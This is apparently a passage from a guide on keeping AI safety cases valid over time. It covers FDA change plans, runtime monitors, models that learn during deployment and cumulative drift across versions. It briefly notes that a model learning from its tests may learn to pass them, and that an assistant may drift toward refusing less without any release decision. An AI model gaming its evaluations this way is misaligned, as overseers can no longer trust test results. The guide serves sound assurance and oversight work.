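Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-ray images. Its plan might let it convert the model to 8 bits for one named chip and release the result, provided that the share of fractures missed on 5,000 stored images rises by at most half a percentage point. Converting the model for a different chip would fall outside the plan. The guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart for that decision. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that such guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

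The main advantage for traceability is that the company sets the test and the limit before it sees any results, just as it should with a tolerance. Other companies can do this without a regulator by writing the table above into the safety case with a numerical limit in each row, although any such plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw.

### Keeping the case up to date in service

Changes in a model's surroundings can undermine the safety case even if the model itself stays the same. A dynamic safety case is one that developers keep updating as evidence of such changes arrives. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy. They argue that in other safety-critical industries, the case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

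*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) explains how to build monitors from the assumptions in a safety case. For example, an object classifier that is right 87% of the time and encounters a certain kind of object once in ten hours makes a mistake about every 77 hours. If the encounters become hourly, the same model makes a mistake about every 8 hours. A monitor that counts the predictions can raise an alarm when the encounter rate changes.

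People then decide what the alarm means for the case and write a change impact report. They may restrict where the system operates without changing the model. If developers retrain it, Picardi and colleagues want them to repeat only the assurance work that the change affects. It is still unclear how to do this safely, since a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects. Picardi and colleagues had no method for assuring part of a model that learns in increments. Until such a method exists, developers should reassess every behavioural property whenever the weights change.

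### Models that learn in use

The claim tree assumes that a snapshot stays fixed, but some models could adjust their weights after each conversation. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains how this undermines earlier evaluations. Suppose users often object when a programming assistant refuses a request, and most have a legitimate reason. The model may gradually learn to refuse less, even though nobody attacked it or decided to release a new version.

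Sub-claim 1 fails after the first update, because the snapshot in the test report is no longer the one in use. Constant retesting does not fully solve this, since a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. A chat service that only stores notes about a user is easier to handle, because its weights stay the same and the team can treat the notes as part of the input.

The article proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, keeping detailed logs of what it has learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. None of these methods is fully developed. In the meantime, a company can collect the lessons from live use, apply them to a copy of the model, then freeze and evaluate the copy before releasing it. The model learns more slowly this way, but every released version has a hash and test results.

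### When small changes add up

One objection to all this is that many harmless updates can add up to a harmful one. The objection is right about any team that compares each version only with the one before. If f₀ is the original and fₙ is the version after n updates, then for any input

|fₙ − f₀| ≤ |f₁ − f₀| + |f₂ − f₁| + … + |fₙ − fₙ₋₁|.

Nine updates that each move an output by 0.001 can together move it by 0.009, three times the weight estimator's tolerance of about 0.003. Random, independent changes would partly cancel, and their typical total would be about 0.003. A team can't count on that, because updates often move the output in the same direction, for example when each one makes the model a little faster but less precise.

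The cure is to compare every new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Suppose a model may lose less than 3 points of its refusal rate, and these are the true rates:

| Version | Refusal rate | Change from predecessor | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | | |
| 1 | 94.2% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 93.3% | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 92.5% | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 91.6% | −0.9 | **−3.4** |
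| 5 | 95.8% | +4.2 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 92.4% | **−3.4** | −2.6 |

Version 4's drop from version 3 seems acceptable, and only a comparison with the original shows that the model has lost too much performance. Version 6 is within the limit for the original, but it has lost most of the improvement in version 5, which suggests that the latest update broke something.

Sampling error makes the comparison with the original even more important. If the margin of error is about 2 points, a loss of 0.9 points from one version to the next can't be distinguished from no change, however many times it happens in a row, but a loss of 3.4 points from the original is detectable.

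To make this comparison years later, the team has to keep the original snapshot, the software that runs it and its recorded answers. The original GPUs may be gone by then, so the recorded answers may be the only reference left. The team should also add new prompts from time to time and run the original model on them while that is still possible, because developers gradually tune a model to any test they use repeatedly.

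A new version should become the reference only after a full evaluation against the original requirements. If a team instead made each accepted version the new reference, version 4 would pass again.
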